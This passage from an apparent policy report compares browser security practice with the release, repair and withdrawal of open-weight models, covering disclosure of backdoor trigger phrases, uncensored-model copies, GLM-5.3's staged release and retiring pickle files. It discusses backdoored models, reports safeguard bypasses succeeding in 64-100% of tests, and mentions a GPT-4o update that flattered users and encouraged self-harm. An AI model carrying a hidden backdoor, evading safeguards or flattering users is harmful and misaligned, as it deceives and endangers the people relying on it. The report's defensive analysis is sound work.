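| When a repaired base is ready | Makers of derivatives | Rebuild their models and test them |
| 30 days after the repair, or day 90 if there is none | The public, with the phrase | Test any copy, including private ones |

The public warning about a backdoor comes much earlier than the details of a browser flaw would. Whoever planted the backdoor already knows the phrase that triggers it, so silence protects users only from other attackers. A public warning also reaches everyone who makes derivative models, without a mass mailing that somebody would leak. Project Zero's early notices are a partial precedent. Willis argues that they reveal almost nothing, because everyone assumes that complex software has flaws. A warning that names a backdoored model reveals more, and some people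 will start searching for the phrase. They would have to guess an arbitrary string of words, so it seems realistic for defenders to have a head start of a few weeks.

Runtimes are a poor place to block the phrase during this period. If the runtime is open source, anyone could find the phrase by reading the filter's code, just as attackers can find a flaw in Chrome by reading a public fix. A host can keep its filter private.

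Publishing the phrase is the hardest step to judge, because it lets a firm check its own model with a single prompt but also lets an attacker target every firm that hasn't done so. The hub could postpone the decision by testing uploaded models without revealing the phrase. But the law firm may have trained its adapter on confidential contracts and never uploaded it, so it needs the phrase itself. Publication after 30 days seems right for a backdoor, since users are willing to act and most of those who follow the news will have done so by then. If a prompt makes many companies' models give instructions for a weapon, the finder could instead describe the weakness in general terms and give the exact wording only to people working on defences. Whether the hub should also withdraw the flawed base model is a separate decision.

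### What a repair involves further down the chain

Once the developer releases a repaired base, the firm can load its adapter on top of it. Because the adapter was made for slightly different weights, the firm has to check that it still works well on its contracts, and may have to retrain it. The hobbyist then repeats the merge, the stranger quantises the new version, and the laptop user downloads another 13.5 gigabytes.

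Some of this work has a shortcut. Write A for the flawed base and A + Δ for the repaired one, so that Δ is the difference between the two sets of weights. A simple merge, as before, has the weights (1 − α)A + αB, where B is the other parent. Replacing A with A + Δ gives

(1 − α)(A + Δ) + αB = [(1 − α)A + αB] + (1 − α)Δ

Anyone who knows α can correct a direct merge of the base by adding (1 − α)Δ to it, without having the other parent, B. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as a new merge would have produced. It still inherits any backdoor in B, and it needs a new test because a repair that works in the base may not work in a mixture.

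Adding Δ, the change in weights that repaired the base model, may not repair a fully fine-tuned model. Training from the repaired base would have produced different weights, and fine-tuning may have changed the same weights that Δ is meant to correct. Adding Δ also fails for a quantised file unless its maker goes back to the full-precision weights.

Each handover delays the repair and reduces the number of people who get it. If 80% of those at each of the four steps adopt the repair, about 41% of laptop users (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) end up with a repaired model. This assumes that the firm, the hobbyist, the stranger and the user are equally likely to adopt it. The stranger is probably less likely to, since they may have converted thousands of models and forgotten this one.

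### More people who can repair, fewer who must

The developer of a closed model can replace it on its own servers, and every customer gets the fix at once, even those who never hear of the flaw. But if the developer denies that the flaw exists or has lost interest in the model, customers can do little except complain.

Tse and colleagues point out that when a model's weights are open, outside researchers can check the developer's statements against the model's behavior and attack the model with the same tools that criminals would use. Outsiders can also publish a repaired version without waiting for the developer. This is an advantage for the law firm if the base model's developer planted the backdoor.

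The disadvantage, as Tse and colleagues note, is that an open-weight update works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. The Chromium record suggests that many won't. The makers of Cursor and Windsurf had paying customers and access to free, public fixes, yet both products fell six versions behind. A hobbyist who uploaded a merged model last spring has much less reason to return to it. Openness makes it more likely that someone will find and fix a flaw in a popular model, but it does little for a person who uses an old derivative and doesn't follow the news.

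A hub could narrow the difference by concentrating on the accounts that repackage the most models. If the busiest quantisers replaced their files within a few days, most new downloads would be safe even if thousands of small derivatives were left unfixed. The hub could also notify logged-in users who had downloaded an affected file. It could then publish how many people had moved to the repaired version, which Project Zero can't do for FreeType or most of the other software in its table.

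## Withdrawing a model after release

A hub that learns of a backdoor in a base model can delete the model within minutes, but everyone who has downloaded it keeps a working copy. Browser makers have long had a similar problem with certificates, because a thief who copies a website's private key can keep using its certificate until browsers refuse it. At first, browsers checked with the certificate authority (CA) whether each certificate was still valid, but this protected almost nobody. The two methods that work better depend on features that model files lack.

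### Why asking the CA failed

When a site loses control of its private key, the certificate authority (CA) revokes the site's certificate, declaring that browsers should stop trusting it. On his blog, ImperialViolet (2011), Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, described two ways for browsers to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The CA can publish a certificate revocation list, a long signed list of serial numbers for browsers to download. Or the browser can check a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) and receive a signed answer.

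Both methods need the CA's server to respond. A later post on ImperialViolet (2014) explains that a browser that gets no response can either reject the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail). Browser makers chose soft-fail because, under hard-fail, one CA's broken server could make large parts of the web unreachable.

Soft-fail checks offer little protection against a real attack. A thief who has stolen a bank's key has to intercept a customer's connection to the bank to exploit it, for instance by running the Wi-Fi in a café. The thief can then also block the browser's query to the CA, and the browser connects anyway. Langley, in ImperialViolet (2012), compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks were also slow, with a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second, and they revealed to the CA which sites people visited. Google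 soon switched them off in Chrome for most certificates.

Some certificate authorities (CAs) wanted browsers to bring back online revocation checks. In *Certificate lifetimes*, a 2017 CA/Browser Forum mailing-list discussion, Kirk Hall argued for the CAs that even if 10% of queries got no timely answer, the other 90% would make users much safer. The reply quoted Langley's comparison of these checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Hall's argument holds if the failures are random, as when a server is slow. But an attacker causes the failure deliberately, so the unanswered queries would include most of the ones that mattered.

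### Pushed lists and shorter lifetimes

Google compiles a list of revoked certificates, which Chrome downloads in advance and checks on the user's machine. An attacker in the café then has no revocation query to block. Browser makers used pushed lists like this to block eMudhra's weak intermediate certificates within days.

Such a list has to be small, so Google had hoped to include only important revocations, such as those that follow a stolen key, and to leave out administrative ones, where a certificate changed but nobody suspected a theft. ImperialViolet (2014) acknowledges that this sorting mostly did not happen, and critics faulted Chrome for leaving many revocations off its list. Mozilla later developed CRLite, which compresses nearly all revocations into a file small enough for Firefox to download regularly.

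The other answer is to make certificates expire sooner. The longest permitted lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life, half that life remains on average, which is 100 days now and about 24 days from 2029. The browser needs only a clock to check the date, so this works even when an attacker blocks every other connection. But site owners have to renew far more often, which in practice means automating renewal.

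### Why a model file can't usefully expire

A model file has no expiry date, and it may sit on a laptop that never goes online again. A developer could write a date into the file and ask the makers of runtimes to enforce it, but this would not work as it does for website certificates. A website holds its certificate, but the visitor's browser checks the date, so a thief who steals a bank's key can't make the bank's customers accept an expired certificate. Whoever holds a model file also controls the check, and can change the date, the clock or the runtime. An expiry date would do the most harm to honest users, such as the law firm from the earlier examples, whose contract assistant might suddenly stop working.

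Putting expiry dates on approvals would make more sense. A bank could approve a model for 90 days at a time and stop using it unless someone rechecked it. This follows from the record with website certificates, and it works only because the bank wants the protection.

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues accept that a developer can make a model much harder to obtain by no longer offering it, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

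### How uncensored models spread through copies

The September 2026 study of uncensored models by 10a Labs shows how quickly other people take over a model's distribution. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest an uncensored model and 12 more ambiguous ones, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents. They also collected everything published by 15 prolific makers. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted the 17,727 results:

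| Category | What it means | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Someone intentionally altered the model's safety behaviour | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistribution | Someone repackaged an existing uncensored model so that it is easier to run | 8,164 |
| Merge | Someone blended models | 547 |
| Malicious dataset | Data, not a model | 178 |
| False positive | The search terms matched something irrelevant | 5,367 |

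GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. Two repositories can also contain the same weights. The split between originals and copies is therefore approximate, but a moderate error would not change the finding that copies far outnumber originals.

Different people mostly do the two jobs. At least 1,055 accounts made originals and at least 1,011 repackaged them, but only 24% of the makers also did any repackaging. Of the makers, 61% published just one uncensored model. Repackaging is much more concentrated:

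| Account | Copies of uncensored models | Share of all copies | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | A self-described team that takes public requests |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | Picked models whose names or descriptions suggested they were uncensored |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% | Converts models of all kinds in bulk |
| mlx-community | 218 | 3% | About 4,000 members who convert models for Apple computers |
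| tensorblock | 127 | 2% | Three people running an automated conversion service |

The number of copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4. Other people made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from one account, huihui-ai, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two. Deleting an original may well remove it from public view if nobody has repackaged it, but most users of a deleted huihui-ai model would still have several copies to choose from. Most people who want to run the model on a laptop would download a compressed copy anyway.

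10a Labs concludes that removing original models does not meaningfully reduce their availability. It cites Triangle104, whose profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs says the account's 936 repackaged models persist as copies elsewhere, but it reports no search for those copies and does not explain who removed the account. The conclusion is plausible because so many originals already had copies under other names. But the study counted copies before any takedown, so it does not show how many would remain afterwards.

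A hub also needs to find the original model and all its copies before deleting any of them, then delete them together. While the original is still online, someone who wants a deleted copy back can ask mradermacher to make another. Deleting only the original leaves the existing copies available to users.

### The odds of finding every copy

Finding every file is hard. If a hub had a 90% chance of finding each file, independently of the others, its chance of finding all n files would be 0.9ⁿ.

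| Files to find | Chance of removing all of them | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| One original | 90% | 0.1 |
| One original and two copies | 73% | 0.3 |
| One original and nine copies | 35% | 1 |

To have a 95% chance of removing an original and two copies, the hub would need to find each file more than 98% of the time. The 90% figure is invented, and the chances of finding each file are not independent. Copies labelled with their parent model are easy to find together, while a copy that an uploader has renamed to avoid attention may never turn up in a search. The calculation also covers only one hub, leaving out ModelScope, Ollama's library and users' own disks. Anyone with a surviving copy can upload it again.

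### What removal still achieves

Removing a model from a hub makes it harder to find. It disappears from search results, links in old tutorials stop working, and programs that fetch the model by name can no longer install it. If the model contains malware, this achieves most of what the hub needs, because potential victims aren't looking for malware. Removal also deters people who are curious about an uncensored model but won't search several sites for it.

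The 10a Labs study did not compare downloads before and after a takedown. Its closest measure is a count of GitHub applications that use uncensored models. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama's library matured. That was several months before a new tool made uncensored models much easier to produce, so the supply of models can't explain it. Use seems to depend more on how easily people can install a model than on how many models exist.

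This is only a correlation, and interest in building all kinds of AI applications was growing at the time. Still, it suggests that removing a model from a library with one-command installation would reduce casual use, even if copies stayed up on less convenient sites. A hub could test this by publishing download counts for each removed model and its known copies in the months before and after removal.

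A hub should also leave a notice at the model's old address instead of an error page. People who return for an update would learn why the model was removed and whether they should delete their copy. Keeping the address in use would also stop someone else from reusing the name.

### A shared blocklist of file hashes

When one hub removes a model, other hubs may not learn of it. Malicious browser extensions stayed in Microsoft's store for an average of 551 days after Google removed their Chrome versions. Model hubs could reduce such delays by sharing a list of the hashes of withdrawn files, and runtimes could check it before loading a model.

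The list would be small enough to push to every runtime, as Google does with Chrome. A SHA-256 hash, the usual kind, is 32 bytes, so one for each of the 11,635 originals and copies that 10a Labs counted would take up about 370 kilobytes. Even with ten files per repository, the list would be under 4 megabytes, and a laptop could check it offline.

But even the slightest change to a file gives it a new hash. An uploader can edit the description stored inside a GGUF file without touching the weights, or change one weight by too little to affect the model's answers. Someone who quantises the model again may change the hash unintentionally, because of the rounding differences that Liu and Tsai found. Once one person uploads an unlisted version, everyone else can download it.

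Exact matching works much better on files that people already have, because those files don't change. If a hub discovers a backdoor in a file that 10,000 people have downloaded, a runtime with the blocklist can recognise every unaltered copy and warn its owner. The blocklist would work as a recall notice for people who want one, though a criminal could still upload the same backdoor in a file with a different hash.

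Soft-fail would also be less of a weakness for models than it was for certificates. Someone who exploits a stolen certificate has to control the victim's connection and can therefore block the check, whereas someone who uploads a malicious model normally has no control over the downloader's network. A runtime that can't fetch the latest list could reasonably use the last one it received, display the list's age and open the model anyway. Refusing to open anything would mainly hurt people who chose a local model to work offline.

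Researchers have developed looser ways to match models. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from its weights. A developer can also watermark a model, for example by training it to behave in a distinctive way or adding a faint pattern of noise to its weights. Tse and colleagues caution that people can defeat both family-tree methods and watermarks with some effort.

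These methods identify a model's ancestors, so they would also flag the harmless relatives of an uncensored model, as near-copy matching would. They would be more useful when the ancestor itself is the problem. In the earlier example of a backdoored base model with 5,000 derivatives, a hub could use them to find derivatives whose uploaders did not name the parent.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week hold

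Because developers can't recall weights, they have to take most precautions before publishing them. Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones by risk. A green model gets a full release. A yellow one gets a restricted or staged release, in which the developer gives access to a few people and then gradually to more. A red one stays unpublished until the developer re-evaluates it. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend that others prepare for the consequences.

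Z.ai, which co-wrote that framework, tried a staged release with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to its model card on Hugging Face, the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected during later training. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds flaws, the score rose only from 77.2 to 84.5. Since anyone could already download GLM-5.2, Z.ai mainly held back a better ability to build attacks.

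| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, gave selected security partners access and promised the weights in about two weeks |
| 28 August | Z.ai published the weights |
| 6 September | Hugging Face's page listed 410,074 downloads in the past month, 37 quantised versions and 3 fine-tunes |
| 17 September | The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of the model's hacking ability |
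| 29 September | Anthropic published its tests of the model's safeguards |

Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Wagner is not independent, because Concordia AI wrote the risk framework with Z.ai, but the delay itself is on the public record. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Z.ai released the weights of a sibling model sooner, by 27 August.

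Z.ai's decision to release GLM-5.3 quickly became irreversible. According to the September figures, the model had been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times nine days after publication, although one person or company can account for many of those downloads. With 753 billion parameters, GLM-5.3 is too large for most home computers, but a well-funded criminal group can rent the hardware to run it.

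According to 凤凰网, Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a company with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service. Anyone else may download the model, fine-tune it and use it commercially. The condition covers some of the hosts with the most customers, but these companies already have good reasons to watch for abuse, and the condition does not apply to small hosts that ignore abuse.

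### Did the delay prevent anything?

Critics of gating argue that it postpones access without preventing misuse, and much of what happened with GLM-5.3 supports them. Z.ai had added systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring and skip verification. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

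The training against malicious tasks does come with the weights, but it was weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic benefits from this comparison because it competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models. However, GLM-5.3's weights are public, so anyone can repeat the tests on that model.

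Two weeks was also short compared with the time it takes to fix software. Z.ai had said on 14 August that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. Even Chrome and Firefox took about a month or more, on average, to release fixes for the flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021. At that speed, a flaw that a security partner reported on the first day would usually still have been unfixed when the weights came out, though some companies are faster now.

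A longer restriction can achieve more. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the lasting approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

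Even a lasting restriction on one model protects people only until another developer publishes something comparable. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly able to build complete attacks without human help. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag suggests such a gap is not unusual. An open-weight developer can therefore argue that delaying longer is pointless because a rival will publish anyway. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody waits, and defenders lose time to prepare. GLM-5.3 was well ahead of its predecessor at building attacks, so delaying its release by some weeks would have helped defenders.

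A developer could make the pre-release gate more credible by stating in advance which results would stop the release. Z.ai announced the approximate release date before the evaluation had finished, so outsiders had little reason to think that a bad result would stop it. Developers and outside evaluators should also test a version of the model without refusals. Casper and colleagues surveyed the leading open-weight models and knew of only one, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests from before release. Outside assessments also need to come earlier. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but it published this finding 20 days after the model became available to download.

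Giving the weights only to approved users, such as security partners, is riskier than letting them use the model on the developer's servers, because anyone who has the weights can leak them. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly.

### Releases that a developer could switch off

A developer could keep the power to withdraw a model by using a design such as split deployment, in which the user downloads most of the model and the developer keeps a few of its layers on a server. The two parts must exchange data each time the model produces a word, so the developer can disable every copy by turning off the server. Casper and colleagues warn that this exchange slows the model down and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Researchers do not yet know how much harder reconstruction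 becomes as the model grows or the developer hides more of it.

A developer could also lock a model to particular secure chips, which many users would not have. Or it could publish the model in encrypted form and keep control of the step that prepares each user's input. Current methods for computing on encrypted data are practical for models with tens of millions of parameters, but GLM-5.3 has thousands of times as many.

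Casper and colleagues suggest these designs as intermediate stages before a full release. They do not count them as open weights, because the user can't run the whole model independently. A split deployment might suit the law firm while it tests a new model, but it would not suit a hospital that chose open weights so that patients' records would never depend on an outside server.

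## Retiring unsafe file formats and defaults

Deleting a malicious model doesn't stop the next attacker from using the same trick. If the trick depends on a file format, a hub can stop it for every model at once by retiring the format, but many honest uploaders may rely on that format. Browser makers have the same problem when a web feature proves dangerous, and they deal with it through deprecation.

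### How Chrome removes a feature

Chrome for Developers' *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome* outlines the procedure, and Byers (2017), in *Blink principles of web compatibility*, explains how the engineers make their decisions. Blink is the part of Chrome that turns code into visible pages. The steps are:

1. Measure. Chrome counts the page loads that use a feature, and Google publishes the totals.
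2. Supply a replacement. Engineers look for another way to do the same job, and sometimes write code that imitates the old feature with newer ones.
3. Announce. They post their intention on a public mailing list and publish the dates.
4. Warn. Chrome displays a message in the tools that web developers use.
5. Switch the feature off by default.
6. Leave a temporary exception. A website can register for a deprecation trial, which turns the feature back on for that site for a limited time. Companies may also get a setting for their own machines.
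7. Remove the code once websites have stopped relying on it.

Three of the engineers who oversee Blink must approve any serious breaking change. The group considered more than 200 proposals between April 2013 and March 2017 and approved some plan for about 85%. Their main measure is the share of page visits that a change would affect. The last column applies each level to the 771 billion pages that, according to Byers, people view in Chrome each month.

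| Share of page visits | Chrome's description | Visits a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Large | 771 million |
| 0.001% | Small but non-trivial | 7.7 million |
| 0.00001% | Generally trivial | 77,000 |

The engineers treat these levels as a rule of thumb. They blocked one kind of link because criminals were using it for phishing, even though it accounted for 0.05% of all navigations. Removing a type of pop-up window that appeared on fewer than 0.006% of page views caused far more trouble, because many company systems depended on it and had no good substitute. The counts also miss people in China and users of other browsers built on Chromium. They miss many businesses too, as Chromium's *UseCounter Wiki* cautions. Removing a Chrome feature with a measured use of 0.0000008% once severely disrupted customers who ran the browser on public kiosks.

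In *Criteria for deprecation vs. removal*, a mailing-list discussion, one Chrome developer suggested issuing warnings for unwanted features with up to about 1% use, hoping to reduce their use. The discussion also included the objection that warning about a popular feature and then keeping it teaches developers to ignore warnings.

Contacting the right people can matter more than contacting many. A bug in a popular JavaScript library could have stopped many mobile sites from scrolling in a new version of Chrome. Writing to the sites one by one had almost no effect. Chrome's engineers then helped the library's developers publish simple instructions that were easy to find on Google, and nearly all the affected sites had the fix within a week of the release.

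### Flash, HTTP and third-party cookies

Flash had serious, recurring security flaws, but in 2014 most people still came across it every day. Its replacement was HTML5, a newer web standard that lets browsers play video and run games without a plug-in.

| Date | Step | Desktop Chrome users who met Flash each day |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Chrome still runs Flash widely | About 80% |
| September to December 2016 | Chrome plans to block over 90% of Flash content, then prefer HTML5 | Not given |
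| July 2017 | Adobe, Flash's owner, sets the end of 2020 as its last date | 17% |
| Early 2018 | The main browsers already run Flash only after a click | Under 8% |
| End of 2020 | Adobe's support ends and browser makers complete the removal | Not given |

Fortune (2016) reported the 2016 plans, and the later usage figures come from Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* and Fudzilla's *Flash gets old and runs out of steam* (2018). Fortune (2017) reported that Apple, Microsoft, Google and Facebook supported Adobe's announcement. Website owners who wanted to keep Flash therefore had no major browser to send visitors to and could not expect security fixes from Adobe.

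HTTP, the web's original way of sending pages, has no encryption, so anyone on the same network can read or alter a page in transit. HTTPS adds encryption and the certificate check. In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report that the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. During those years, free certificates removed the main cost of switching and Chrome began labelling HTTP pages "Not Secure", but progress then stalled.

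*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains why the label was not enough. People overlook it, and it appears only after the insecure connection has exposed them. If an HTTP address immediately redirects to a secure page, the label never appears. In 2022 Google added an optional setting that tries HTTPS first and asks the user before falling back to HTTP. It later tested turning the setting on by default for a small share of users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

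Google announced a year ahead that Chrome would warn people by default before opening HTTP sites, and it contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. It planned to turn the setting on in spring 2026 for more than a billion people who had chosen extra protection. Chrome 154 made it the default on 22 September, according to 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026), and by 21 October the change covered all users. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for insecure sites that a person visits regularly. It also exempts private addresses, such as a home router's, because thousands of networks use the same address and no certificate authority can establish who owns it. People can still reach other HTTP sites by clicking through the warning or turning the setting off.

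Google's attempt to retire third-party cookies, by contrast, failed. An outside company, usually an advertiser, stores these small files in the browser through other people's websites to recognise the same person from site to site. In January 2020 Google said Chrome would phase them out within two years. It postponed the date three times, blocked the cookies for 1% of users in January 2024, and abandoned the removal that July. By October 2025 Google had also listed several of the intended replacements, including Topics and Protected Audience, for phase-out.

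Apple's Safari has blocked third-party cookies by default since 2020, so breakage alone does not explain Google's failure to remove them. Google also sells advertising, and rivals complained that the change would hurt them more than Google. Britain's competition regulator obtained a promise from Google to settle the regulator's concerns before removing the cookies. The replacements were also meant to reveal less about each person, which made them less useful to advertisers.

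The cases of Flash, HTTP and third-party cookies seem to differ mainly in what people had to give up. A site owner who moved from Flash to HTML5, or from HTTP to HTTPS, kept the same videos and pages and lost nothing they valued. An advertiser who gave up third-party cookies lost the tracking, which was both the harm and the reason for using them. It also helped that use of Flash and HTTP had fallen to a small fraction of its former level before browser makers took their strictest steps against them.

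### Safetensors and PyTorch's new default

A Pickle file can run a program when someone loads a model. Pickle resembles Flash more than cookies, because hardly any honest publisher wants that ability for its own sake. Hugging Face released another format, Safetensors, in September 2022. A Safetensors file contains a short description of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves, so it has no instructions to execute. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library began saving models in this format by default in late 2023. In April 2026 Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). The move should make it easier for other companies to rely on Safetensors.

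PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use to build models, took a second approach. In late 2022 its developers added an optional restricted loader, which reads pickle files but permits only a short list of functions needed to rebuild ordinary weights. From version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that the restricted loader would become the default. Version 2.6 made the change on 29 January 2025, according to *Weekly Project News*. The developer mikaylagawarecki warned in *BC-Breaking Change* that files containing a whole model object instead of just its weights would now fail to load. Users could approve extra functions one at a time, or restore the old behaviour with the setting `weights_only=False`.

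*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this would break in 1,426 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the restricted loader forbids. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

Some libraries responded by turning off PyTorch's protection in their own code. One is flair, a text-analysis library. Anyone who follows the instructions for its popular English model for finding names of people and places loads an unrestricted pickle file without choosing to. Chrome's deprecation trials are safer because each covers one website and expires, whereas PyTorch's exception has no end date and a library can use it on behalf of all its users.

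PickleBall, a program by Kellas and colleagues, offers a narrower exception. It reads a library's source code to work out which functions the library's models should need, and blocks all others. In a test, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, which still leaves too many harmless models to break without warning.

A new default also protects only people who install it. OSV's *GHSA-69w3-r845-3855* (2026), a security advisory published more than 14 months after PyTorch 2.6, describes a flaw in Transformers that could let a malicious file run code on machines with an older version of PyTorch. The restricted loader also had a flaw that could let a malicious file corrupt memory and perhaps run code. PyTorch 2.10 fixed it, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the operating system's packaged copy of 2.6 as vulnerable. A restricted loader is therefore a useful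 stopgap, but Safetensors is the better long-term choice.

### How much pickle is left

Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files, and 21% of models came only in that format. In a newer count, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%.

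Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026, and checked doubtful files instead of relying on file names. The difference between their figures therefore doesn't show that use fell by four fifths in a year. Most new publishers have probably moved to safer formats, and much of the remaining pickle is probably in older models. But OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM all published pickle files in the period Qin and colleagues studied, and the most popular had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

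Download counts are harder to interpret. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that repositories containing pickle files were downloaded 2.1 billion times in March 2025, up from 500 million a month two years earlier. But about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered Safetensors, and many programs use the safer format when both are available. The roughly 400 million downloads of pickle-only repositories are probably a better guide to how often users have no safer format to choose.

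Counting uploaded files also exaggerates the problem. The 1.3 million pickle uploads that Ohayon and colleagues reported probably include many copies of `training_args.bin`, a small settings file that Transformers writes automatically. If the library saved those settings as plain text, many of these pickle files would disappear without uploaders having to do anything. One set of developers could fix thousands of cases, as with the JavaScript library that stopped pages from scrolling.

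Hugging Face already warns about pickle files, but perhaps too often. Of the 8,859 files in Qin's study with a valid scan result, 2,998 carried a "caution" label. When a third of files have the same warning and nothing further happens, users learn to ignore it, as Chrome's developers feared.

### Models that ship with their own code

Safetensors offers no protection if the user also has to run a program from the repository. Developers of a new type of model often need to supply one because existing software may not support the way the model combines its weights. They add Python files that implement the new design.

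*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code for loading models in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. The share was higher on two other hubs, at 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. The study counted any repository with a tag or file name that suggested custom code, so some of these models may load without it. The number of new repositories of this kind on Hugging Face grew from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

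Most of the main programs no longer run this code silently:

- Transformers runs it only if the user agrees, normally by setting `trust_remote_code=True`.
- PyTorch's own hub used to print a warning and run the code anyway. Since version 2.11, released in March 2026, it asks for confirmation unless the source is on a trusted list (PyTorch).
- llama.cpp and Ollama don't use a repository's Python files. Their developers build support for each model design into the program, so users may have to wait for a new one.

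The Transformers setting is a weak safeguard because people copy it along with the rest of a model's instructions. Siddiq's example of a model loaded this way is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open-weight models. The user's consent also covers whatever code is in the repository when the model is loaded, even if someone else has since taken over the account and changed it. Transformers lets users specify a fixed version but doesn't require it. A safer default would record the hash of the code the user approved and require new approval if the code changed.

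New model designs still depend on the option, so it is too early to remove it. A hub could instead treat each use as temporary. Once Transformers supports a design directly, the hub could stop serving the old Python files by default and tell users to drop the option.

### A timetable for ending pickle on a hub

Pickle's retirement is further along. A hub can stop distributing pickle files by default, stop opening them on its own servers, and ask library developers to do the same, but it can't stop people from opening them on their own machines. The following timetable is a proposal based on the browser cases. "Pickle's share" means the percentage of weight downloads in which the user's program fetches a pickle file.

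| Step | Earliest date | Level that triggers it | What the hub does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | January 2027 | None | Publishes pickle's share each month, for each library |
| Replace | April 2027 | Three months of figures | Converts pickle-only models to Safetensors, starting with the most downloaded |
| Announce and warn | July 2027 | Converted copies cover 80% of downloads from pickle-only repositories | Publishes the later dates and links each warning to the safe copy |
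| Refuse new pickle-only models | January 2028 | Under 10% of new popular repositories contain pickle | Rejects the upload and offers to convert it |
| Switch off by default | January 2029 | Pickle's share is under 3% | Serves pickle only from repositories with a six-month exception |
| Remove | January 2031 | Pickle's share is under 0.1% | Moves the remaining files to an archive that ordinary programs can't fetch from |

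Both the date and the level have to be met before the hub switches pickle off, unless pickle's share stops falling for a year although safe copies are available. In that case, the hub should switch it off anyway. HTTPS adoption had been flat for about five years when Google announced its new default, and Thompson and colleagues concluded that waiting longer would let the risk continue indefinitely.

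Qin's figure of 9.3% already meets the level for refusing new pickle-only models. The hub should still wait until 2028, because uploaders deserve notice and some libraries have no other way to save their models. The 3% level is close to HTTP's share of page loads when Chrome changed its default. Chrome's developers would consider the 0.1% level at the last step large use. A hub can accept that level because a malicious pickle file can take over a computer, and because a determined researcher could still retrieve an old model from the archive.

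These dates would be unrealistic if the hub had to wait for users to move by themselves. Flash use fell from 80% to 17% in three years, or by about 40% a year. If pickle's share starts at u₀ and declines at that rate, it reaches a lower level u after

t = ln(u₀ / u) / 0.52 years

Nobody has published the current share. If it is 20%, it would take about 3.7 years to fall to 3% and more than ten years to fall to 0.1%.

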